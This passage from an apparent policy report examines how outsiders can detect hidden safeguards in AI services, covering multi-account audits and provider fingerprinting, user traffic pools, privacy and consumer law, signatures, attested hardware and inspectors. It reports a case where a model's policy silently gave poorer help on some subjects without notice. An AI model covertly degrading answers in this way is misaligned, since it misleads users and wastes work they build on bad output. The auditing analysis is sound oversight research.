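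Using several accounts can show whether a policy depends on who is asking, and keeps one account's history from affecting every result. But providers may be able to link the accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes how a provider trying to catch people who copy models can find groups of accounts that one program controls. Once another alarm has identified a few of the accounts, the timing of requests can help identify the rest within tens of minutes. The provider can also delay the end of one account's answer by a secret random amount and check whether other accounts react. An audit that one program runs through 50 accounts could look much like an attempt to copy the model.

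Pooling the traffic of real users avoids this problem, because the users act independently and their requests need no disguise. It can also cover subjects that no auditor thought of. But the pool has to include users the policy affects. If a policy affects 0.1% of organizations, a random sample needs about 3,000 organizations to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. For a policy like Fable 5's, recruiting AI developers would work much better than sampling at random.

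Privacy law limits what such a pool can collect. Conversations often contain names, health details and business secrets. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizers need a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, and a user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the chat. A safer design would keep the conversations on users' devices and share only measurements such as refusal counts, reply lengths and response times. Those measurements can reveal refusals and delays but not a subtle drop in quality.

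Audits also work better unannounced, because a provider can suspend a policy during an audit it knows about. Small checks on random days over several months are harder to anticipate than one large audit. But a provider's terms of service may restrict automated testing, extra accounts or attempts to probe its safeguards, and the provider can close accounts that break these rules. An auditor can ask for permission first, but doing so alerts the provider to the audit.

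### What could confirm a suspicion

A notice from the provider is the most direct evidence. Claude's apps and API now give one for flagged requests. In some other Claude interfaces, according to Anthropic's revised system card, each switch of model produces an event that a program can log. A notice or event shows that a safeguard acted on a particular request. A stated reason for a refusal shows what the classifier concluded, which may be wrong. If there is no notice, a separate policy may still have acted silently.

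The EU's AI Act requires services to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on the models. Neither duty requires a notice on every answer that a filter or fallback has affected. Consumer law may offer more protection, because EU rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit misleading omissions and the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. A company that sold access to one model and secretly served another could be liable under either. A case about hidden safeguards would be harder to win if the company had disclosed them somewhere in its documents. The GDPR also lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, which might include labels that a classifier attached to their messages.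 Companies may try to withhold trade secrets, however.

Digital signatures would help customers detect tampering by a relay. The developer would sign each reply along with the model's name, the prompt and the settings, and the customer would check the signature with the developer's public key. A relay couldn't change the reply or attribute it to another model without invalidating the signature. If the relay added hidden instructions or lowered the reasoning effort, the signed prompt or settings wouldn't match what the customer had sent. But a signature shows only that the developer vouched for the reply, so the developer could still sign one that it had weakened itself.

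Attested hardware can provide evidence about the developer's own service. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to tamper with. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the program and weights it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Users can then compare the hash with a published one. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust protection against software-level substitution, but say it requires open-source serving software and a reliable way to distribute or verify the hashes.

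The guarantee covers only what the hardware measured. If another server adds a hidden prompt before the request reaches the protected area, or filters the reply afterward, the hash of the weights doesn't change. To rule this out, the measured software would have to handle everything from decrypting the user's message to encrypting the reply. Each reply would also need its own attestation, because the provider could otherwise send some requests elsewhere. Even then, a policy the developer trained into the weights would pass attestation. For a closed model, the hash mainly shows whether customers are getting the same version and when that version changes.

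*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses cryptography to let a provider prove that it ran the model correctly without revealing the weights. This could help with claims that outsiders can't otherwise check, such as the number of hidden reasoning tokens on a bill, since a false count leaves no trace in the answer. As with attested hardware, a proof that a certain model produced a reply might not reveal an added prompt or a filter. Detecting those would require the provider to also prove what text went into the model and what happened to the reply afterward.

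A trusted inspector with access to internal records could answer many of the remaining questions by reading the system prompts and filter rules, running the same tasks with and without a safeguard, and looking up what happened to particular requests. The inspection would be stronger if an outside auditor secretly sent requests first and gave the inspector the list afterward, when the provider could no longer treat them specially.

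Anthropic already lets outside evaluators test different versions of its models, including some without harmlessness training. But tests before release don't show what the company will serve months later. The public also has to trust that the inspector is independent and that the provider has handed over complete records.

### Secrecy or notice?

Anthropic argued for secrecy because a visible rule is easier to work around, so the provider has to make it broader and interrupt more honest users. The revised system card is consistent with this trade-off. The company wrote that it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of its visible classifiers to launch quickly, and would work on their precision later.

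But secrecy is probably least effective against the competitors Anthropic had in mind. A rival laboratory has experts, test suites and strong models, so it may well notice that Claude's help with training infrastructure is oddly poor. A student or small company usually lacks these means of comparison. Some critics worried that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hurt academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

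Users who see a refusal lose one answer and can look for help elsewhere, but a hidden policy can also waste the work they build on a bad answer. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" for this sort of purpose. When Anthropic reversed the policy, it agreed with users in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

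A provider could compromise, for example by publishing the restricted subjects and sending each account a monthly count of affected requests. The delay would keep evaders from getting quick feedback, and an inspector could check the counts. Honest users would at least learn that some of their work needed rechecking. But people may run code from a model within minutes of receiving it, and a notice that arrives weeks later can't prevent the damage.
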